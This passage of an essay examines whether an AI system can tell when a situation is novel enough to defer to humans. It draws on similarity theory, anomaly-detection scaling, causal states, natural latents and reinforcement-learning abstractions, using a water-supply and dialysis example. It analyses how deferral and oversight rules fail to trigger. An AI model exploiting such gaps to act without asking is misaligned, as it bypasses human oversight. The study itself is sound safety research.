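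The size of the penalty now replaces the familiarity threshold. To protect against events whose descriptions are ten bits longer, the designers must make the penalty 1,024 times as large. The upper bound on the expected number of deferrals for safety grows in the same proportion, but it doesn't grow with how long the agent is in service. The agent also hands control to mentors at random times to learn from them, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether anyone can tune this trade-off for real tasks. The agent as defined is not computable, so any such experiment would have to use an approximation. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike, and will forgo a beneficial outcome that no mentor could have brought about.

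The length of a description depends on the language used. The sum K + C is low for "a dialysis patient loses water" only if the agent's observations contain information about dialysis and the agent's programming language can state the event briefly. The choice of language makes little difference to theorems about penalties of unlimited size, because switching languages changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits. But it can matter a great deal for an agent with a particular penalty. If one language needs ten more bits than another to describe that event, an agent using the longer description needs a penalty 1,024 times as large for the same protection.

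## Whether similarity can be read off the facts

Every version of the deferral rule so far requires its designers to supply something, such as a list of categories, a distance measure, or a language for describing events. They could skip this work if the facts about situations determined which situations are alike, because the system could then find the right level of abstraction from its own records. According to the circularity argument, which has four premises, the system can't do this.

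1. The facts alone do not fix which situations are similar. Someone has to select respects and a threshold.
2. A selection fit for deferral must separate situations in which humans would want different things.
3. No standard free of values reliably makes that separation.
4. A system able to make the separation already has the values that deferral exists to protect.

The conclusion is that a system cannot justify its grain without presupposing those values.

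In the water supply example, the engineers would want the system to lower the pressure in an ordinary district but keep it up in a district with people on home dialysis. By premise 2, a suitable grain has to distinguish these districts. By premise 3, no standard that leaves out values can reliably do this. By premise 4, a system that draws the line in the right place must already understand what the engineers want, so it had little need to ask them.

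How serious this is depends on what "presuppose" means. If the system uses humans' full values, in the sense that it can work out what they would want in any situation, deferral would be nearly pointless, since the system would already know that it should keep the pressure up and would be asking only for formal approval.

The system might instead use part of humans' values. It can know that dialysis matters to a decision without knowing, for instance, whether to interrupt one patient's treatment to keep ten thousand households from running out of water, so humans still have a real decision to make. But the system's list of relevant features may be incomplete, in which case it will fail to ask about whatever the list omits.

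The system might instead trust only a procedure for finding the values. For example, it could ask a panel of engineers, doctors and residents every year which features they want it to watch for, and use whatever they list. The system would need no view about dialysis, but its designers would need some reason to think the panel would mention it. Philosophers have similar procedures for their own disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) credits Goodman, an American philosopher, with describing what later became known as "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

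If the conclusion holds only for some of the values, or only for trust in a procedure, then deferral needs some moral input from people but can still work. All of this matters only if there is a selection to make, as premise 1 asserts.

### Counting every property

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe published a proof that counting all the properties two situations share, instead of selecting respects, cannot determine how similar they are. Quine (1969) describes such counting as one's "first hasty suggestion" about what similarity is. Watanabe called his result the ugly duckling theorem because, if similarity is a matter of counting shared properties, a swan and an ugly duckling are exactly as similar as two swans.

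Four situations are enough to prove it. Let A and B be pressure reductions in a district without dialysis patients, A by day and B by night. Let C and D be pressure reductions in a district with dialysis patients, C by day and D by night. Treat membership in each set of these situations as a property. Each situation is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets.

A and B share a property when a set contains them both. C can be in or out of that set, and so can D, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair also shares four properties, because the count depends only on the situations being different from each other. With n situations, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

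A deferral rule that used this count would be useless because every new situation would be equally far from every precedent. The system would defer on all new situations or on none, depending on the threshold.

Most of these sets are hard to exclude on logical grounds, as the following table shows, even though they don't seem to be properties worth counting. For example, nobody would list membership of {A, D} among the features of a pressure reduction.

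| Reduction | Dialysis patient in the district? | At night? | Exactly one of these two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two of the three features determine the third, so a log of any two contains the same information. But how alike the situations are depends on which two the log records. If it records "dialysis" and "night", the situation least like A is D, which differs from A in both. With "dialysis" and "exactly one", it is C, and with "night" and "exactly one", it is B. If the log records all three features, every pair of situations agrees in exactly one, so all pairs are equally similar.

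"Exactly one" looks contrived to someone who starts with "night" and "dialysis", because its definition mentions both. Someone who started with "dialysis" and "exactly one" could define "night" as the feature present when exactly one of those is, and would find "night" just as contrived. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, calls this relativity "logico-linguistic" and proves a general theorem that also covers Goodman's well-known puzzle about an artificial colour word.

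### Fewer properties, or unequal ones

The claim that all pairs are equally similar is absurd, so one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong. According to Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the argument relies on a theorem and two assumptions. The first is that every predicate, meaning anything one could say of a thing, has a corresponding property. The second is that similarity depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't.

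Blumson points out that the argument works just as well with finitely many predicates, as it does for the four pressure reductions, so a better theory of infinity would not help. Philosophers usually discuss the infinite version, which can make the problem seem to come from counting infinite totals.

Another possible solution is to recognize fewer properties, but it is easy to remove too few or too many. If we allow only properties that something actually has, the number of properties each pair shares stays the same, because any property shared by two existing things is one that something has. If we allow only the most specific descriptions, each thing has a single property and shares it with nothing, so every pair has a similarity of zero. A water system using that list would treat every situation as novel, as it would at full detail.

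The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list between these extremes. It includes "red and square" if something is both, but excludes negative and either-or properties. Blumson repeats an objection by John Bacon that makes this list collapse too. "Red" is logically equivalent to "either red, or both red and square". Since Armstrong excludes either-or combinations of different properties, "red" can stay on the list only if "red" and "red and square" are the same property. By the same reasoning, "square" and "red and square" are the same property. So "red" and "square" are the same, and a thing that is both has only one property.

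Blumson doesn't claim to refute every restricted list. The theorem wouldn't apply to a list that included "dialysis" and "night", with their opposites, but left out "exactly one". Defenders of such a list would then have to explain why it should include those features.

He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. A restricted list is a special case, with a weight of 1 for each property on the list and 0 for the rest. He also proposes some general rules for these weights, which run from 0 to 1. A property that everything has gets weight 0. A property's peculiarity is 1 minus its weight. If nothing can have both of two properties, the peculiarity of having one or the other is at least the sum of their separate peculiarities. It can exceed the sum because "red" and "green" may both be perfectly natural although "red or green" is not.

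These rules exclude some weights, but they do not determine whether the dialysis case is familiar. For the four reductions, one assignment that satisfies all of Blumson's rules gives weight 1 to "by day", to "by night" and to each set with a single member, weight 0 to the set of all four, and weight ½ to the other eight sets that have members. If the similarity of two reductions is the weight of the properties they share divided by the weight of all the properties that either has, A has a similarity of 0.29 to C and 0.20 to B. Giving weight 1 to "dialysis patient" and "no dialysis patient" instead of to "by day" and "by night" swaps the two figures. A system that had only A on record, and deferred whenever similarity fell below 0.25, would cut the pressure in C without asking under the first assignment and would ask under the second.

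### Luggage and three glasses

Goodman thought that importance could not settle questions of similarity once and for all. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of a 1972 essay, Goodman (2020) counts shared properties the same way as in Watanabe's theorem, except that he leaves out the empty set. Four things therefore have 15 properties between them instead of 16, but any two still share four. He agrees that it would be better to count only important properties, or to add up their importance, but objects that importance shifts with context and the interests of whoever is comparing.

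His example is luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may notice shape, size, colour, material and make, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about each bag's destination and owner. Suppose the counter holds a black case of 10 kg, an identical black case of 30 kg and a red trunk of 30 kg. The bystander will pair the two black cases and the pilot will pair the heavy case with the trunk, and neither is mistaken about the luggage.

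A mistake would be more serious in his other example. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the plain water is much more like the red water.

Goodman makes a similar point about prediction. He is certain that the future will resemble the past, but not how. Given a few points on a graph and any later point, some curve will pass through them all, so every possible next result continues some pattern in the data. The water system's 400 precedents fit the pattern "the engineers approve pressure reductions" and the pattern "the engineers approve pressure reductions where nobody is on home dialysis" equally well. The 401st case continues one of these patterns and breaks the other, and the precedents give no reason to prefer either.

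The difficulty remains even when we compare things on one measurable quality, such as the pitch of musical notes. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it, which is closer in frequency, or the C an octave higher, and either answer is legitimate. In the water system's log, 23:00 and 01:00 are 22 hours apart if the system subtracts one number from the other, and two hours apart on a clock.

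Biologists have tried to classify organisms without making such choices. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on classification in science, recounts the history of numerical taxonomy, a movement that grew with the computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Its supporters hoped that algorithms working on plain measurements would produce "theory-free" groups. But the algorithms produced too many possible groupings, which varied with how the researchers combined the measurements. The data also did not determine how similar two organisms must be to belong together, so the researchers had to choose a threshold. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists used 90%, 95% or even 99%. Classifying by similarity therefore requires choosing a threshold as well as the respects in which to compare organisms.

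### Similarity within a context

Goodman's examples show that similarity depends on context, but it can still be useful because an exact definition can include that context. Goodman himself accepts that similarity is clear enough once the circumstances of a conversation are fixed, much as motion is clear once we say what it is relative to.

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave one such definition. List the features of each thing that matter in the context and give each a weight. Then

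similarity of a to b = θ × (weight of shared features) − α × (weight of features only a has) − β × (weight of features only b has)

where θ, α and β are numbers that also depend on the context. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a, as people's judgements often are. Peter Gärdenfors, who works on concepts in cognitive science, proposed a geometrical alternative. Each respect, such as colour or pitch, has its own space with its own distances, and a context brings some of these spaces into use and stretches or shrinks their axes. The pilot and the bystander then use different spaces, and each has a perfectly definite measure of similarity.

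Goodman also objects that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is redundant. Calling two bags similar in being black means only that both are black. The objection holds for single shared properties but not for distances. Water at 19.9 °C and water at 20.1 °C are close in temperature even if the only categories in use are "below 20" and "20 or above", so that the two share no category. A measure that combines several such distances contains information that a list of shared properties lacks, and the distance version of the deferral rule relies on that information.

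So a designer who knows the context can define similarity precisely and use it. For deferral, though, the context has to be known before the novel case arrives. At an airport, the people comparing bags already know whether they are loading an aircraft or looking for their own. The water company chose its features for balancing reservoirs, and that context no longer fits in the 401st case. Tversky found that people tend to give little weight to a feature shared by everything they are comparing, until something without it joins the comparison. None of the first 400 districts had a dialysis patient, so an engineer reviewing them would have had no reason to notice that they had this in common. Evolving Thoughts remarks that Tversky's measure returns only what its user has put into it.

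### Rarity and the choice of scale

A system that defers whenever a situation is improbable, instead of judging similarity, can still give verdicts that depend on the scale of measurement, even though how often things happen looks like a matter of fact. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so detectors often use probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that changing the scale can then change the verdict, even if the system knows the true density perfectly.

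Suppose a sensor reports the speed of water in a pipe as a fraction x of the maximum, and every speed between 0 and 1 is equally common. The density is 1 everywhere, so no speed stands out. Another sensor on the same pipe reports the kinetic energy of each litre, again as a fraction of the maximum. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so this sensor's reading is y = x². To find the density of y, divide the density of x by the rate at which y changes as x changes, which is 2x:

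density of y = 1 ÷ (2x)

At x = 0.1 this is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and at x = 0.9 it is 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56. These values differ by a factor of nine, although the two speeds were equally ordinary before.

This happens because squaring moves small fractions closer together and large ones further apart. One per cent of readings fall between speeds of 0.90 and 0.91, and one per cent between 0.10 and 0.11. In energy, the faster readings range from 0.8100 to 0.8281, which is nearly nine times as wide as the slower readings' range of 0.0100 to 0.0121. A detector that flags any density below 0.6 would flag nothing using speed, but using energy it would flag every speed above 0.83, a sixth of all readings. If the sensor reported the square root of speed, the density would be 0.63 at x = 0.1 and 1.90 at x = 0.9, so the slow readings would look anomalous instead.

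Distances also change with the scale. Speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as speeds of 0.8 and 0.9, but on the energy scale the gaps are 0.03 and 0.17. With a familiarity threshold of 0.1, the second pair would be exactly at the threshold on the speed scale but count as dissimilar on the energy scale.

Other recodings can change densities more than squaring does. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a designer can recode the data so that every point has the same density, or so that the densities match almost any continuous score chosen in advance. The recoding is reversible, so it loses no information. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution doesn't solve the problem, because with two or more dimensions, some recodings swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

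Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose a scale to mislead a detector, but data often reach a detector through processing that nobody fully understands, and the default scale can be a poor one. They construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and a few are white. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but in the numbers that encode colour, the blacks are about a thousand times as common as the whites and spread over a thousand times as much space, so the two have the same density. A perfect density detector accepts the white pixels as normal and flags a dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

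The argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not change when someone recodes the data reversibly. A critic could reject this principle and insist that some scales are simply right. That position is reasonable, but a critic who takes it concedes that someone has to choose a scale and that the frequencies don't determine which one.

Two methods make the judgment of novelty independent of the scale. One is to use the probability of whole categories instead of density. A tenth of the readings lie between speeds of 0.8 and 0.9 whether the log records speed or energy, but someone has to decide where the categories begin and end. The other is to divide the density of normal data by the density expected of anomalies. Recoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. This method requires a guess about what anomalies will be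 like, and Le Lan and Dinh prefer it partly because it makes that guess explicit. For the water system, someone using this method would have to assign some probability to an emergency that the log has no field for.

### Selection for purposes that are not moral

Premise 1 holds, at least in the sense that logic, a complete list of properties and a complete record of frequencies don't determine how similar two things are. Something else has to give some respects more weight than others. But the reasons for this are mathematical and apply to pixels and musical pitches as much as to patients, so they don't show that the choice of weights has to be moral.

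*The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) takes that further step, proposing a theory of science in which the concepts we use to know the world must merge with evaluation guided by "occasion-dependent values". The ugly duckling theorem doesn't require this, because any unequal weights would satisfy it, including ones drawn at random or chosen to predict when pipes will burst.

The circularity argument requires the selection to draw on the values that deferral exists to protect, and a wish to predict burst pipes is not among them. If every purpose counts as a value, then the pilot who sorts bags by weight is making a value judgement and selection involves values by definition, but that does not meet the requirement. A safe selection also need not come from concern for safety. A chemist who wanted to know only which of Goodman's liquids would dissolve zinc would group the two glasses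 of water together and put the acid on its own, which is the grouping that keeps the thirsty person alive.

The weights may also come from the world itself. Blumson leaves open whether they reflect what people find important, as Goodman held, or an objective naturalness, as the American philosopher David Lewis held. If Lewis was right, some respects are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, and a system might discover which ones as it discovers other facts. The dialysis case is a harder test of that idea than the three glasses, because the water in the pipe is chemically the same whether or not a patient depends on it.

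## Whether nature or prediction can supply the categories

According to premise 3 of the circularity argument, no value-free standard reliably separates situations in which humans would want different things. Lewis's idea that some properties are natural, whatever anyone wants, threatens this premise, and so does the idea that properties can be ranked by how well they help with prediction. If properties were ranked by naturalness or by predictive success, a system could defer whenever a situation was new in a highly ranked respect, and nobody would have to tell it what matters.

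Two pairs of situations test this idea. In the consent pair, the water company plans the same pressure reduction in two districts, with the same forecasts of pressure and flow. The residents of one district voted for the reduction in return for lower bills, but the company never asked the residents of the other. A good description separates the districts, because people would want the system to check with someone before going ahead where nobody agreed. In the valve pair, the company plans to lower the pressure in two disused mains. A sticking valve makes the flow in one main cycle through dozens of levels, while the flow in the other is steady. No damage can result and the engineers would approve both reductions, so a good description treats the two situations as the same.

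### Grue, kinds and natural properties

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past cases fit more than one pattern. A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we generalize using "green", we expect emeralds first dug up in 2101 to be green, but if we use "grue", we expect them to be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lesson is that we need to distinguish "projectible" predicates, which support predictions about new cases, from the rest. Goodman's solution was to favour predicates that people have long used to make predictions. For the water system, that means favouring "pipe material" over "dialysis", which has never appeared in its records.

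Quine proposed that projectible predicates pick out kinds, and that people have an inborn sense of which things are of a kind. Natural selection explains why this sense works as well as it does, since animals that generalized badly tended to die before breeding. Scientists then correct it, for example by grouping whales with other mammals instead of with fish.

This explains why people expect green emeralds, but it doesn't give a system a safe level of abstraction. Natural selection favoured the similarities that helped our ancestors survive, and they had neither mains water nor dialysis. The kinds that science substitutes for the inborn ones are suited to explanation, so two districts with identical hydraulics belong to the same hydraulic kind whether or not anyone voted.

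Lewis held that the ranking is a feature of the world. He thought a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and things that share them are objectively alike. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of these, the less natural it is, so "grue" ranks below "green". But "water at 3 bar" then ranks far above "the residents agreed", because a definition of agreement in terms of mass and charge would have to cover votes, signatures, nods and everything else that can count as agreeing. A system that weighted similarities by naturalness would give pressure much more weight than consent. The ranking could therefore be objective and still be wrong for deciding when to defer.

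### Grouping histories by what follows them

Neither philosopher provides the method for computing categories that an engineer needs, but Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) offer one in *Computational Mechanics*. They quote Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, which sorts animals into groups such as those that belong to the Emperor and those that have just broken a flower vase. They object that we learn nothing about animals from this scheme, and they argue that good categories are the ones that help us predict.

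Their method sorts histories, each consisting of everything observed up to the present. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. Suppose a gauge reports each hour whether the pressure in a district is normal or low. After a low hour, a tank refills and the next hour is always normal. After a normal hour, there is a 20% chance that the next is low, whatever happened earlier. Two low hours never occur in a row, so five three-hour histories are possible.

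| Last three hours | Chance that the next hour is low | Causal state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 20% | After normal |
| Low, normal, normal | 20% | After normal |
| Normal, low, normal | 20% | After normal |
| Normal, normal, low | 0% | After low |
| Low, normal, low | 0% | After low |

In general, two histories share a causal state only if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Here we need to compare only the probabilities for the next hour, because only the latest reading affects what comes next. A 24-hour history can take 121,393 forms, but all of them fall into the same two states. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, an ε-machine. (This ε is unrelated to the familiarity threshold.) From "after normal", the machine stays in that state with probability 0.8 and moves to "after low" with probability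 0.2. From "after low", it always returns to "after normal".

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states, and that any other grouping that predicts as well splits those states further and stores more information. For a given set of things to predict, this fixes the grain exactly. It is the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information. The method also avoids two of the earlier difficulties. The ugly duckling theorem doesn't apply because the method never counts shared properties, and a reversible change of scale relabels the histories without changing how they are grouped.

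However, the method needs the true probabilities, and a log provides only estimates. If low pressure follows one kind of history 20% of the time and another kind 20.1% of the time, the two kinds belong to different causal states. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 2.5 million observations of each kind, or more than 280 years of hourly readings for each. In practice, someone has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore and how much evidence to require before splitting a state. A large network, such as a city's water supply, makes this harder. *Tools for network dynamics* warns that the number of causal states may become a problem in extended systems with irregular connections.

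The grue problem arises here too. When a history is new, the log has no record of what followed it, so the system has to infer the probabilities of what comes next from other histories, and the log doesn't determine how. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs assume a stationary process, meaning one whose statistics stay the same over time. That assumption rules out emeralds that turn up blue after 2100, but it also rules out the social and technical change that makes deferral valuable over decades.

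Even with perfect probabilities, grouping situations by causal state misclassifies both test pairs. The two districts in the consent pair support the same forecasts of pressure and flow, so they share a causal state, and a precedent from the district that voted applies to the one that didn't. In the valve pair, the steady main has one state and the other main has dozens, one for each stage of the valve's cycle. The system would defer at every new stage, even though nobody uses that pipe. The grouping is therefore too coarse for the first pair and too fine for the second, so no single change in coarseness would correct both.

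### Concepts that different minds would share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same ones. If it is right, an AI system would come to share many of our categories just by learning about the world.

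Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one mind's concepts must be available to another. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent is natural over two sets of observations if it satisfies two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, neither set of observations carries any further information about the other.
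2. **Redundancy.** Either set alone is enough to work out the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk. The level of a reservoir could work the same way in a water supply. If gauges in the north and south of a district both depend on the reservoir, an engineer can work out its level from either set of readings, and any remaining fluctuations in the two sets may be unrelated.

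Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both sets of readings, and that each explains the connection between the sets with a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then any such latent Bob chooses determines hers. This is because everything the two sets have in common passes through Bob's latent, by mediation, and Alice's latent is part of what they have in common, by redundancy.

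Wentworth and Lorell also prove that this guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use either the northern or the southern readings themselves as his latent, since both choices trivially satisfy mediation. For Alice's latent to be recoverable from any latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be recoverable from each set of readings alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The results allow for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 flips of the same coin nearly always give the same answer, and knowing their result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer. (A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty.) By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

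If the conditions hold, engineers and an AI system can be sure that each could express the concept "reservoir level" in terms of the other's model. That would help with deferral, because the system's question is useless if the engineers understand it differently than the system does. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions and divide up the observations in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument that minds will tend to use natural latents when they exist. For example, a system with limited capacity has reason to store the smallest summary that still connects one set of observations with the other.

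Consent is not a natural latent over pressure readings, because no gauge shows whether anyone voted. It may well be one over the minutes of a public meeting and the letters residents write afterwards, because either source would show whether they agreed. So the theory can accommodate consent, but someone has to direct the system to the letters. In the valve pair, the position of the sticking valve could be a natural latent over the gauges upstream and downstream of it, even though nobody cares about that position.

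Another difficulty is that a summary of the district focused on what is relevant far away could easily omit a dialysis patient's need for water. That need affects one household's readings and almost nothing in the rest of the network.

### Whether separately trained models agree

If the hypothesis is true, minds that develop separately should end up with similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the sorting of the world into categories before they hear the words. But babies also share a biology and needs, which could explain the agreement just as well. Neural networks make a better test, because researchers can vary their design and training.

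Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which gives a distance between any two inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used captioned pictures. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then calculated the share that matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

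The agreement score between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, though chance would give about 0.01 with the settings used (ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs). Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference. They also limit the hypothesis in ways that matter for a water system. It covers systems trained to do many tasks well, and they accept that special-purpose systems might not converge. Two models also can't converge if their inputs carry different information. For example, a pressure gauge can't convey that the residents refused, just as a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

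Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for a match. To correct for this in 204 pairs of models, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity above the level this produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart those inputs are.

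This matters because a familiarity threshold is a distance. If Gröger and colleagues are right, two models could find the same nearest precedent for a new case while only one places it near enough to act on.

Agreement about neighbours may be limited to coarse categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. The ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024, but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million. As the collection grew, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, the score between vision and language stayed stable. A vision model may match a picture of a car with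 another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make.

The water system has to get the fine distinctions right. Two models could easily agree to group pressure reductions together and separate them from burst mains. But the 401st reduction differs from the other 400 within that category, and Koepke and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of data agree little about differences within a category.

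Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they test for different kinds of agreement. An input's ten nearest neighbours tend to be closer to it in a larger collection, so the drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly an effect of scale. Shi and colleagues also object to the correction that Gröger and colleagues used, because it can reverse a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected scores kept the direction of the original trend. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence on overall distances as an open question.

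They also prove, in simplified models, that the training procedure and the objective determine which features of a representation recur when researchers train models independently, although some of their results on ordinary trained networks contradict the predictions. If they are right, whoever chooses the objective has already influenced the categories. In one of the simplified models, two learners with different objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, so a threshold would again have no shared meaning.

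Other recent work disputes what the agreement is evidence of. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings and only 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that chance can inflate CKA scores, so the comparison needs some caution, but it shows that a high score need not come from learning about the world. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* adds that two models may agree on one range of inputs and differ elsewhere. Agreement on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on novel ones, which are the inputs a deferral rule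 has to recognize.

Even complete convergence wouldn't show where the categories come from. A model trained on human writing probably represents consent, since people often write about it. But they write about it because they care about it, so the category would come from their values by way of the text. That may be a good source for an engineer, but it doesn't refute premise 3, which concerns standards free of values.

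### Predicting people as well as pipes

Defenders of prediction can answer the consent case by giving the system more to predict. If it must also forecast complaints, votes and lawsuits, its forecasts for the two districts will differ, so the districts fall into different causal states. Forecasting hospital admissions would do the same for the dialysis case. Shalizi and Crutchfield's method is not limited to predicting pressure and flow. This is a good reply, since it shows that the method failed on the consent pair only because the target was too narrow.

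Someone still has to decide which consequences the system should predict. Nearly any two situations in a city differ in some consequence, even if only in where puddles form, so a system that had to predict every observable detail would again need to describe each situation in full.

The decision about which outcomes to predict need not rest on a value judgment. A designer might include complaints only because the company already logs them, but complaints may not reflect what people want. Residents who never learn that the company should have asked them won't complain, and neither will a patient who dies. If the company falsely told one district that it had voted, and nobody found out, forecasts of complaints could be the same there as in a district that really voted.

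A designer who noticed this might replace complaints with what the residents would say if they knew the facts and were asked. The new target distinguishes the deceived district from the one that voted. But the designer chose it for an evaluative reason, that informed agreement matters. And if the system could predict the residents' answers accurately, it would already know most of what it would learn by asking, as premise 4 claims.

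Between these extremes, the designer can choose a prediction target for an evaluative reason without giving the system the answers. A designer can see that votes, complaints and hospital admissions all bear on people's welfare or wishes without knowing whether one district's refusal should outweigh a shortage in another. The appeal to prediction therefore does not refute Premise 3, because only an evaluative choice of target gives any reason to expect the system to separate situations correctly. However, the designer can make that choice knowing only part of what people value.

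### What prediction can contribute

A predictive method can suggest distinctions that nobody thought to list. For example, a home dialysis machine may draw water steadily for hours, so a system that forecasts each household's flow could find that some homes use water differently, without any concept of dialysis. It could show engineers a few examples so they can judge whether the difference matters.

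The same method would also pick out the sticking valve. If the engineers ranked the proposed categories by how much each improved the forecasts, the valve might well rank above the dialysis machines, because its cycle accounts for large changes in flow and a few households account for very little. Someone who knows what the water is used for has to choose between them.

Even after the engineers have agreed to compare situations by household flow, they need the same knowledge to set the threshold. A drop in flow of a few per cent may not affect a garden sprinkler but may stop a dialysis machine, and the two drops can be equally easy to forecast.

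## Whether the stakes can supply the categories

An engineer can ignore the sticking valve because nothing can go wrong, and attend to the dialysis machine because a patient could die. This suggests basing the categories on stakes instead of forecasts, so that two situations count as the same when nothing at stake depends on telling them apart. This approach handles both pairs of situations that prediction failed to classify correctly. It puts the two disused mains in the same category because neither can cause harm, and the two districts in different categories if it matters whether the residents agreed.

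Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, have made this idea exact. Their usual model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy.

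### What a category has to preserve

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman described five ways of grouping states, which differ in what the states in a category must share. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates them in order from finest to coarsest.

| What states in one category share | How the reward enters | Does planning with the categories still find the best policy? |
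|---|---|---|
| The reward for every action, and the probabilities of moving into each category | Directly, and again through the categories | Yes |
| The Q-values under every policy | Summed over the future, for each policy | Yes |
| The Q-values when all later choices are the best ones | Summed over the future, for the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its Q-value | Determines both | Yes |
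| The best action | Determines it | Not always |

A grouping that meets the requirement in one row also meets those in all the rows below it. Each row's requirement depends on the reward, so a designer has to choose a reward before using any of these definitions.

The last row can fail when a system plans ahead. Suppose pumping from the river is the best action both when a reservoir is half full and when it is nearly empty. A system that merges the two states will still pump when it should, but its plans will treat draining the reservoir as no worse than leaving it half full, so it may drain the reservoir to save a little money. A system that plans ahead therefore needs a finer grouping than one that only looks up precedents, which can safely use the coarsest grouping because it takes only an action from each precedent.

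The finest of the five groupings is called bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a standard way to compute it:

1. Put all the states in one category.
2. Split any category whose members give different rewards for the same action.
3. Split any category whose members have different probabilities of moving into some category under the same action.
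4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

A simple example has four states: an ordinary district, a district with a dialysis patient, "everyone well" and "patient in hospital". Cutting the pressure in the dialysis district leads to "patient in hospital" with probability 0.3, and every other choice in either district leads to "everyone well". Both outcomes are permanent. If the reward is 1 in every state, the procedure stops immediately with a single category, even though the system's model includes the exact probability that the patient will end up in hospital. If the reward is 0 while a patient is in hospital, step 2 separates that state from the others, and step 3 separates the dialysis district from the ordinary one.

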